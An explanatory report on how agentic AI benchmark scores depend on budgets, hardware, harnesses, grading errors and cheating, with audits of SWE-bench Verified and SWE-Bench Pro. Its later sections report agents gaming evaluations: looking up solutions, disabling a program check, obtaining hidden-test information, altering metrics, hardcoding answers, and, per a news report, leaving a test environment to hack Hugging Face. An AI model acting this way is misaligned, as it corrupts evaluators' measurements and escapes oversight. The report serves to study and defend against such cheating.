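The mix varies even between the two software benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers' estimates for tasks of average difficulty imply that reach rose by about 25 percentage points and reliability by about 15 from the oldest model to the newest. Token use fell by about a third. On SWE-Bench Pro, reach rose by only 3.5 points and reliability by about 10, so progress there has mostly meant solving the same tasks more consistently. Token use fell by about a fifth.

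Newer models can solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens and make the efficiency gains look smaller. On just the 50 Terminal-Bench tasks within reach of every model, the token saving was somewhat larger, at nearly 40%. These figures are also averages, and AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

This split helps explain how the budget affects comparisons between models. Under a tight budget, a model whose only advantage is using fewer tokens will score higher because it finishes more tasks before the budget runs out. A model that can solve harder tasks may show little advantage until the budget is large enough for those tasks. Evaluations that keep the same small budget for years can therefore underestimate progress.

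### Memory and processing power

The hardware also affects the score. Anthropic noticed this while setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, as described in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The software that runs containers reserves a set amount for each one in advance and shuts a container down if it exceeds a separate limit. Anthropic had set both the reservation and the limit to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerated such spikes.

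Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. From the strictest setting to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 percentage points.

Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amounts cut errors by 3.7 points but raised the score by only about 2, which is within the range of chance. Most of the agents that had crashed would apparently have failed anyway. Increasing resources further cut errors by just 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, this would explain less than half of the rise. The rest seems to come from agents using methods that need a powerful machine, such as installing large software packages or running tests that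 use a lot of memory.

One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing Python's standard data-science packages, and under tight memory limits the container runs out of memory before they write any code of their own. Others write the mathematics from scratch with the tools already there, which is also a reasonable approach and needs far less memory. Changing the hardware can therefore change how the models rank as well as how high they score.

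The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less computing power. Anthropic ran each of 227 tasks ten times at several memory levels, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic also saw pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when many people are using them, but it hasn't measured this properly.

Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers specify both the reserved amount and the shutdown limit, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a shutdown limit of three times the recommended resources. The Terminal-Bench team used a related approach to choose version 4.0's time limits. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. Even a larger lead could come from hardware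 if one company ran the test under strict limits and another ran it with none.

### A common harness or the best one for each model

If every model runs in the same harness, differences in score are easier to attribute to the models. A custom harness may contain much of the solution. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that with a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score reflected what the harness's builders knew about the familiar game, which didn't help with the unfamiliar one.

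This is a good reason to exclude harnesses designed for particular tasks, but a much weaker reason to exclude the Provider Adapter, which keeps a model's reasoning and summarises old messages. Those are general features that contain no knowledge of the games. Some harnesses fall between these two kinds. ARC Prize also tested Astra in one called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code, and Astra built a small set of tools for each game. Astra built the tools itself, but the human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

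Using the same harness for every model can also favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it makes them work in a way they weren't trained for. After OpenAI's July experiment, ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fairer basis for comparison. According to The Decoder, the main disagreement was over whether that setup used an older interface to OpenAI's models that lacked features of the Claude interface. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's claim that the missing memory features made a large difference.

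If companies choose their own harnesses, the scores show more of what each model can do, but they also depend on how much work each company put into the harness. A two-point lead might come from a better model or from a few more weeks of engineering, and outsiders have no easy way to tell how much work each company did.

The better choice depends on what the score is for. To track progress or compare models, McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing every model with the same protocol over the same wide range of budgets. A company deciding which agent to buy should care more about results with the harness and budget it will use. For a safety test, a strong harness and a large budget are better, because a model that fails only for lack of memory or tokens could look safer than it is. ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labeled results from both of its harnesses, which seems the best policy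 where a benchmark's makers can afford it.

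## How finished work is graded

Benchmark makers grade finished work with hidden tests, rubrics, judging models and human reviewers. They often combine these methods, for example by having a model apply a rubric. All of them produce errors, and even modest error rates can change a score a lot.

### How grading errors change a score

A grader can reject correct work or accept wrong work. Let p be the agent's true success rate, a the share of correct solutions that the grader accepts, and b the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The observed success rate is then

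ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

Suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. An agent that correctly solves 50% of tasks scores 0.9 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 55%. One that correctly solves 70% scores 0.9 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 69%. The true gain is 20 points, but the observed gain is 14. In general, the observed gain equals the true gain multiplied by the difference between the two acceptance rates, which is 0.7 here.

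With these error rates, an agent that never succeeds scores 20% and a perfect one scores 90%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true success rate of about 67%. The score is too high below that rate and too low above it.

If a and b are the same for every agent, and a is larger than b, grading errors don't change the agents' order, apart from chance. But a and b may well differ between agents. An agent that writes correct but unusual code will lose more from strict tests, so its a is lower. A newer model may also be better at guessing what the tests check, which raises its score even if its work is no better.

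The share of passes that are undeserved differs from b because it depends on the agent as well as the grader. In the example, which uses the same grader for both agents, wrong solutions account for 10 of the weaker agent's 55 points, or 18% of its passes, and 6 of the stronger agent's 69 points, or 9%.

### Hidden tests

A hidden test runs the agent's code and compares the result with an expected one. Coding benchmarks rely heavily on tests because, once a test is written, anyone with access can easily rerun it on each new model. But tests only cover behavior that somebody thought to check, and they usually don't measure whether the code is readable or documented.

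Some tests are too strict. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A bug report says that a date selector crashes when it receives a very large year, month or day. The report doesn't specify what the selector should return, but the test requires exactly "0-0-0". A programmer could reasonably fix the crash by returning the submitted values, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

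Other tests are too weak. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to add a cache, a store of recently used data. The tests only check what happens when something goes wrong, so the agent can pass with a cache that never saves or finds anything.

Developers may notice overly strict tests more often than lenient ones because they investigate failures more than passes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on reviving old software with agents, reports 28 grader defects found while building its tasks. Of these, 24 caused the grader to reject correct work and two caused it to accept wrong work. In all but one case, the authors had first blamed the model.

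### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. For task validity, benchmark makers should specify tool versions, clear files left by earlier attempts, prevent the agent from accessing the answers and check that a known solution works. They should also look for odd results in trial runs, such as agents failing easy tasks but passing hard ones.

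The criteria for outcome validity depend on how the benchmark grades its tasks. If the grader searches the agent's answer for certain words, it should accept equivalent wording, account for negation, and reject an answer that simply lists every possibility. If it runs tests, people should have checked the tests, and the benchmark's makers should measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If it compares the final state of the environment with a correct one, it should allow for every acceptable outcome and check that the agent hasn't changed anything it shouldn't have. If it uses a model as a judge, the makers should show that the model is accurate and consistent, agrees with human judges, and is hard to manipulate.

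A third part of the checklist covers reporting. Benchmark makers should disclose known flaws, estimate how much they affect scores, and publish statistical uncertainty and baselines.

The researchers applied the checklist to SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. None met every reporting criterion. For five, the researchers measured how large newly discovered errors could be.

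| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | Accepts empty responses to impossible requests, and answers that copy out the whole database | 38–40 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Lets the agent overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Varies the numbers in its test data but not the data's shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
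| WebArena (using websites) | Accepts answers with irrelevant additions, and some empty ones | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | Relies on websites that have since changed | 28 points too low on tasks in the Chrome browser |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could score without doing the work, so they don't imply that published scores were wrong by that much. The KernelBench figure comes from code an AI system wrote, and the OSWorld figure from a real agent's results, so those two are better evidence about real scores.

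### Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

To choose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers independently examine each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a paper introducing another coding benchmark, the engineers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500 tasks. It chose the ones that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

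In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. The tests for one Pylint task, for example, use a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. A SymPy task describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

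OpenAI audited tasks that a good model kept failing, and these are more likely to have unfair tests, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 tasks OpenAI didn't audit could include quite a few more, because a model can pass an unfair test by guessing the missing detail or reproducing it from training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from Django's release history.

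OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

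In one broken task, the instructions show one space at the start of a line, but the tests require two. The engineers were more likely than the agents to report weak tests, naming them as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

The 445 tasks that passed the automated filter got no further review, so the 30% figure could be too low. The two reviews also weren't fully independent, because the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. OpenAI carried out both audits itself, without an independent check of its verdicts.

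Later work by others broadly supports OpenAI's conclusion that unfair tests are common. Aggarwal and Hu had two judging models read the descriptions and tests of every task in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. Both models rated the tests too strict in 23% of Verified tasks and 35% of Pro tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a higher rate in SWE-Gym, a set of similar tasks used for training. In 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%), the tests rejected an alternative fix that a judging model rated reasonable.

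Aggarwal and Hu also checked their flags by running code. They had a model loosen the tests in the flagged Verified tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches (proposed code changes) that the original tests had rejected, all from the benchmark's 30 highest-scoring submissions. This time, 61% of the patches passed. Some would have passed whether or not the flags were right, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected patches passed. If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would solve 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks, but the researchers treat this as an upper limit.

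Weak tests inflate scores. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project whose stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified rejected about 20% of the previously accepted patches from top submissions.

Together, these results give rough estimates of a and b. The top submissions passed about 75% of the tasks on average. If a fifth of those passes were wrong, 60 points came from correct patches and 15 from incorrect ones. Looser tests would add 45 tasks, or 9 points, to the median submission's score, which puts the true success rate at about 69%. Then a, the share of correct patches that pass, is 60/69, or 0.87, and b, the share of incorrect patches that pass, is 15/31, or 0.48. The score is only 6 points too high because the wrongly passed and wrongly failed patches largely offset each other, but a true gain of 10 points would raise the score by only about 4. The 9 points are an upper limit, and the stronger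 tests may also reject some correct patches.

Dan and colleagues, who made SWE-Bench Pro, have since changed or removed 480 of its 731 public tasks, or 66%. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because it includes 228 tasks whose main repair was to the grading software or the environment, often just to a script that ran more tests than necessary. For another 119, the main repair was to add a requirement to the instructions that the tests already enforced. Checking the tasks flagged by their audits took 23 engineers 404 hours.

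Before accepting a revised instruction, the team had an engineer who hadn't seen the original task solve it from the new text. They didn't change tests to match instructions, since that would change what the benchmark measures. One task involved reading the names of Mac applications, and its tests required "Sample" where the instructions led agents to answer "Sample.app". After the team clarified the instructions, all five systems solved the task, which none had solved before.

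On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%. The repairs made the benchmark easier as well as fairer, so this score can't be compared directly with older ones. But it suggests that many of strong agents' remaining failures on the old version were caused by flaws in the benchmark.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that in another outside audit, the company Datacurve found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed. Datacurve has an interest in that result because it has a competing benchmark.

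### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, which is useful when the result is an explanation or a report and there is no program to test. In the Codebase QnA part of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, agents investigate large programs and answer questions about how the programs work. One question asks why a tool for testing websites reports zero connection time for every request after the first. To meet one criterion, the answer must explain that later requests reuse the existing connection.

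Experts write a rubric for each task, with an average of 12.3 criteria. Three experts then review each rubric, and Scale Labs keeps it only if a majority approve. Claude Opus 4.5 judges each criterion separately as met or not met. An agent completes the task only if it meets every criterion.

This rule makes completion rates low even when answers are fairly good. If an agent met each of 12 criteria 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 28% of the tasks. The best models scored about 30% when Scale Labs released the benchmark. The judge's mistakes compound in the same way. If it wrongly rejected 2% of the criteria that an answer met, a fully correct answer to a 12-criterion task would have a 78% chance of passing.

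A rubric covers only what its writers anticipated, so an answer could meet every criterion and still include a serious false claim. Most of the cost is expert time spent writing and reviewing the criteria. A model can then apply them to any number of answers.

### Judging models

A judging model can read an explanation, inspect code or use a program as a customer would. This lets it assess work that is hard to test automatically, and it costs much less than human review.

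Judging models do very well on clear cases. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents look for and repair bugs in web applications, and a judging model opens each repaired application in a browser to check that the bug is gone and other features still work. *SWEeper-Bench* tested three combinations of judging model and browser software on 200 applications. The judges reported the bug as fixed less than 1% of the time on the unrepaired versions and 99.8% of the time on the original programmers' repairs. The average cost ranged from $0.16 to $3.84. Agents' own repairs are probably harder to judge, though, because they may be only partly right.

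Models are less reliable at telling good patches from merely plausible ones. In an experiment described in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), three models each attempted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one of the three patches for each task. Random choices would have scored 76.1% and perfect choices 84.4%. Gemini's choices scored 78.2%, about a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice. A newer model might do better.

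A judge's error rates depend on the model and its instructions. Aggarwal and Hu tested two judges on tasks where earlier evidence had shown whether the tests were too strict. When a flag counted only if both judges agreed, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the sound ones. On a separate group of 138 tasks, repeating the process changed the verdict on six, and replacing the detailed instructions with one paragraph reduced the share of strict tests caught from 81% to 72%. These judges assessed tests rather than agents' work, but there is little reason to think that judges of agents' work are less sensitive to such choices.

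Judging models also tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to text written by models like themselves. The second bias matters when a company grades its products with its own model, as Anthropic does with Claude's working sessions. Adding a judge from another company can help, but it won't catch mistakes that both models make. People still need to check a sample of the verdicts. When automated audits flagged 200 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the engineers working with Dan and colleagues rejected the flags on 45, mostly because the audits had wrongly reported that the instructions gave away the solution.

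### Human reviewers

Human reviewers can consider whether they would use the work themselves. They notice confusing code and missing documentation, and they can accept a good solution that nobody expected. But they are slow and expensive, and they have to repeat the grading for every new model.

Human annotators also make mistakes. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study of SWE-bench-style datasets, describes annotators approving task descriptions that left essential information behind a web link, even though the model being tested wasn't supposed to use the internet.

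METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared hidden tests with human review. In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's work passed their tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points.

METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do the main part of the task correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the whole task had taken the original programmers.

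Four passing attempts is a very small sample, and both projects had unusually high standards. The agent also used a basic harness and a model from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. It does show that a patch can pass every test and still need more work.

In the larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and they were not told which patches came from AI.

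The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, which would turn a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some rejected patches had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models', a difference that test scores can't show. Acceptance by maintainers also seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference in growth was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

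In a small check of patches that had failed the tests, the maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of 27 tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that many SWE-bench Verified tests reject correct work, because OpenAI looked specifically at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most common. OpenAI also asked whether the tests rejected working code, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge the code, which is a higher standard. The values of a and b therefore depend on what counts as success. A patch that works but is badly written is a correct pass if the goal is to fix the bug, and a false pass if the goal is code that the project will accept.

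The maintainers' task wasn't entirely realistic either, because they couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and the agents couldn't revise their work after criticism, as human programmers normally do. METR thinks better instructions or a round of feedback could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't see the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do.

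## Shortcuts and cheating when the agent may do anything

The grading errors described so far can happen by accident, but an agent can also cause them by searching the disk, installing software, going online or editing files. NIST, the US government's standards agency, considers agent evaluations especially hard to protect for this reason.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was implemented, which makes the measurement invalid. METR (2026) relies more on rules, defining cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or adopting strategies that the task disallows. A method that nobody thought to forbid can therefore count as cheating under the first definition but not the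 second.

### Four kinds of shortcut

A model may have seen the answer in training and recall it. A rule against this wouldn't work, because a model can't erase the answer at will and may not detect that it is recalling it. Benchmark makers therefore try to choose tasks that prevent recall, such as tasks that use private code. Recall is also hard to separate from expertise, since experienced programmers rely on memory too. Recall is misleading when a model remembers the fix for one particular bug, because it won't have a memorized fix for a new one.

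An agent may also find a published solution during the test. CAISI distinguishes this from recall because it can happen even when the task is newer than the model. Cybench, for example, uses tasks from past hacking competitions, and people have posted solutions to many of them. CAISI found three attempts in which GPT-5 passed by finding an answer online and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. It counts this as cheating because an agent doing real work couldn't copy an existing solution to the same problem.

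Looking things up is a normal part of programming, so the dispute is about what an agent may look up. Terminal-Bench forbids only searches for the solution to the specific task. An agent could follow that rule and still come across the solution, for example by reading a newer version of a library to learn how a function works.

The third kind of shortcut is tampering with the grader, for example by changing the tests or the expected results. No benchmark has a good reason to allow this. But an agent can also leave the tests alone and write code that passes them without solving the problem. In an example from CAISI, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that set off one of a program's built-in checks, and it disabled the check instead.

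*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, also lists "evaluator-aware patching" as a form of reward hacking, in which the agent keeps or changes code because of what it expects the grader to do. That label seems more debatable here than for changing the tests. Many hidden tests enforce details that the instructions leave out, so an honest agent may have to guess what they check.

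Finally, an agent may find a legitimate method that the benchmark's makers didn't foresee. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from PFDelta, a benchmark on predicting how power flows through an electricity grid. The score measures how far the predictions violate the balance of power in the grid. Claude Opus 4.6, given extra instructions encouraging bold ideas, recognised that it could calculate this error from physical laws without knowing the right answers. It trained a model to reduce the error directly, then used the power-flow equations to refine each prediction. The resulting error was 91.0% lower than the best published model's, compared with 64.4% lower for the method Opus had found without the extra instructions.

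The researchers consider this a real insight into the problem. Someone who wanted to know how much a neural network can learn by itself might object that part of the solution came from the equations.

CAISI reached the opposite verdict on an unforeseen method in CVE-Bench, where agents must use a known vulnerability to produce a certain effect on a server. Some agents produced the effect another way, and CAISI counted this as cheating because the benchmark was meant to test whether they could exploit that vulnerability. A benchmark that measured how much damage agents could do might reasonably count the same runs as successes, since a real attacker wouldn't care which weakness they used.

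### How much cheating CAISI found

Agents cheated successfully in at least 4.8% of attempts on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench and in 0.3% of attempts on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, they cheated successfully by looking up later versions of the code in 0.1% of attempts and by gaming the grader in 0.2%.

The effect on an individual model can be larger than these averages. All five cases of grader gaming that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini. The model attempted 498 tasks, so the five cases added about one percentage point to its score and nothing to the scores of the other models. CAISI published these results in late 2025, and the models it tested are now old.

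### The SWE Atlas change of July 2026

In the Test Writing part of SWE Atlas, agents get a program with some of its tests missing and have to write them. Scale Labs noticed that frontier models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to look up the fixes that the original projects had published, and on 28 July 2026 it announced that it had changed the dataset to prevent this.

The copyleft licences of the benchmark's repositories may offer some protection against recall, but they don't stop an agent from finding the code during a run. The grader probably wouldn't detect copying. It checks that the agent's tests pass on the working program and fail when the relevant code is missing, and then a judging model applies a rubric. A test copied from the project's own programmers could do well on both.

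In the same announcement, Scale Labs said it had raised agents' step limit from 250 to 500 for newer models such as Muse Spark and GLM 5.2. Preventing lookups should lower the scores of models that relied on them, while the higher limit should raise scores. Either change, rather than the model's ability, could therefore explain a difference between scores from before and after the update.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

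The treatment of cheating made a much larger difference in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model would complete half the time. In METR's standard harness, Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested. In some runs it obtained information about hidden tests, and in another, code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

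| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. On this measure, Sol is either about as capable as Opus 4.6 or more than 20 times ahead of it, depending on how METR treats the cheating.

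A simple model shows what each method assumes. Suppose that an agent's runs on a task include *h* honest successes, *f* honest failures and *c* runs in which it passed by cheating. Let *q* be the share of the cheating runs in which it would have succeeded honestly. Without cheating, its success rate would have been

(h + qc)/(h + f + c)

Nobody knows *q*, the share of cheating runs in which the agent would have succeeded honestly, so each scoring method relies on a guess. Counting cheating as failure sets *q* to 0, and counting it as success sets *q* to 1. Discarding the cheating runs gives a success rate of h/(h + f), where h and f are the numbers of honest successes and failures. This assumes that the agent would have succeeded as often in the discarded runs as in the honest ones. With three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheating runs, the three methods give success rates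 of 30%, 70% and 50%, respectively.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring how often an agent does the work as asked, but it can underestimate what the model is able to do, because an agent that took a shortcut might have completed the task without it. Underestimating ability is worrying in a safety evaluation, where the purpose is to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities.

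Counting cheating as success wrongly treats finding the answer as equal to working it out. Discarding runs with cheating is fair only if agents are equally likely to cheat on tasks they can and can't do. If they cheat mostly when honest work is going badly, the remaining runs make them look too capable.

If an agent cheats in every run on a task, discarding those runs leaves *h* and *f* both at zero, and the task has no success rate. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, according to METR's description of the suite, and The Decoder reports that only five take 16 hours or more. The shortage of data on long tasks helps explain why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

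METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. They depend heavily on which runs it identified as cheating and how it scored those runs, and an undetected cheating run counts as a success under all three methods. METR also believes the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It considers 270 hours far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results.

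METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

The choice of scoring method matters less for models that rarely cheat. In December 2026, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported results from the AI security company Gray Swan, which measured how often models reward-hacked in its own test scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If rates on an ordinary benchmark differed even half as much, changing the scoring method could reorder the leaderboard.

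### Countermeasures and their costs

Keeping the tests away from the agent is an effective defence against tampering. CAISI found that several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this never helped them because the grader restores the original files before it runs. This protection is easy to provide when the tests are separate files. It takes more work when the agent needs similar data to develop its solution, because the benchmark's makers then have to split the data and check that none of the test portion remains in the environment.

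Restricting network access makes it harder for agents to look up solutions, but it also takes away a useful tool. CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software their tasks required. Without it, the benchmark's makers have to install everything in advance, and agents are tested with fewer resources than they would have in actual use.

Closing the network doesn't stop agents from finding answers that are already inside the environment. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer left by mistake in a configuration file. Restrictions can also fail. According to Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten*, OpenAI models left their test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

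People or models can also review the transcripts, the records of what the agents did. CAISI had too many for people to read, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, so it gave judging models a rubric of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, plus a general category for anything else. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This guards against false accusations but doesn't find cases the models missed, so CAISI presents its rates as lower bounds.

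METR uses models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a whole evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, although the roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day. Technical breakdowns account for part of the difference.

Reviewers also have to decide how serious an offence must be to change an agent's result. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faulty systems, uses GPT-6 Astra to give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more counts as an attempt, such as looking for solution files, and usually doesn't affect the result. A score of 0.85 or more counts as an exploit, which is successful only if the agent also passes the task. Failing every run at or above 0.3 would reject some honest solutions. CAISI likewise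 found that attempts were far more common than successes. Every model it tested on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, and none guessed correctly.

Once reviewers find a shortcut, they can regrade the affected runs if someone kept the transcripts and finished work. This is much cheaper than running the agents again, but it can only remove undeserved passes. Finding out whether an agent could have completed the task honestly requires a new run with the loophole closed, and the new results may not be comparable with older ones.

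### How Agent4Sci combines these measures

Zhong and colleagues combined several of these defences in Agent4Sci, a set of 25 tasks from 20 scientific benchmarks. Each agent gets a paper, its code and data, and 12 hours to improve on the best published model. The score is a percentage improvement rather than a completion rate, but agents can cheat in much the same ways.

In a pilot study, the researchers gave agents the original materials for 12 tasks and let them report their own scores. They found severe gaming in five tasks, where agents reported results on only a favourable part of the test data, used test data while developing their models, changed how the score was calculated, or wrote final answers directly into the code. They note that this needn't involve bad intent, because scientific code often lacks a clear metric or a fixed division between training and test data.

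The full benchmark splits the work among three agents. The first improves the model but can't access the test data. The second runs the submitted model on the test data and calculates the score. The third checks the first agent's transcript and files for cheating.

The auditors flagged none of the runs. Because the default auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the models under test, the researchers had three different agents re-audit half of each agent's runs, and their verdicts matched the original ones. Auditors from all three model families also caught every known case of cheating from the pilot, and people who checked a sample of the clean runs agreed with the auditors.

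This is good evidence that the protocol stops the kinds of cheating seen in the pilot. It is weaker evidence that no cheating took place, because the auditors were validated on cases that people had already recognised, and both people and auditors could have missed a subtler shortcut.

The protocol also required a lot of human work. Before admitting a task, the researchers had to reproduce the published result, and two reviewers independently checked each reproduction. Three benchmarks needed training code that the original authors hadn't released. Only ten of the 497 candidates from one major conference met all the selection criteria. A benchmark built this carefully therefore covers only the small part of scientific work that has usable code, data and a clear measure of success.

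## From repeated runs to a completion rate

A completion rate summarizes the graded passes and fails as a percentage. Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so the percentage from a single run of the benchmark is only an estimate. Running each task several times makes the estimate more reliable.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The single-run rate, usually written pass@1, is the chance that an agent completes a task on one attempt, averaged over all tasks. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers first used pass@k for programs that write code, where tests can show which attempt works. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where an agent that mishandles one refund in four isn't much use, even if it would get each one right on another try.

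To estimate both, an evaluator runs a task n times and counts the successes, c. For that task,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

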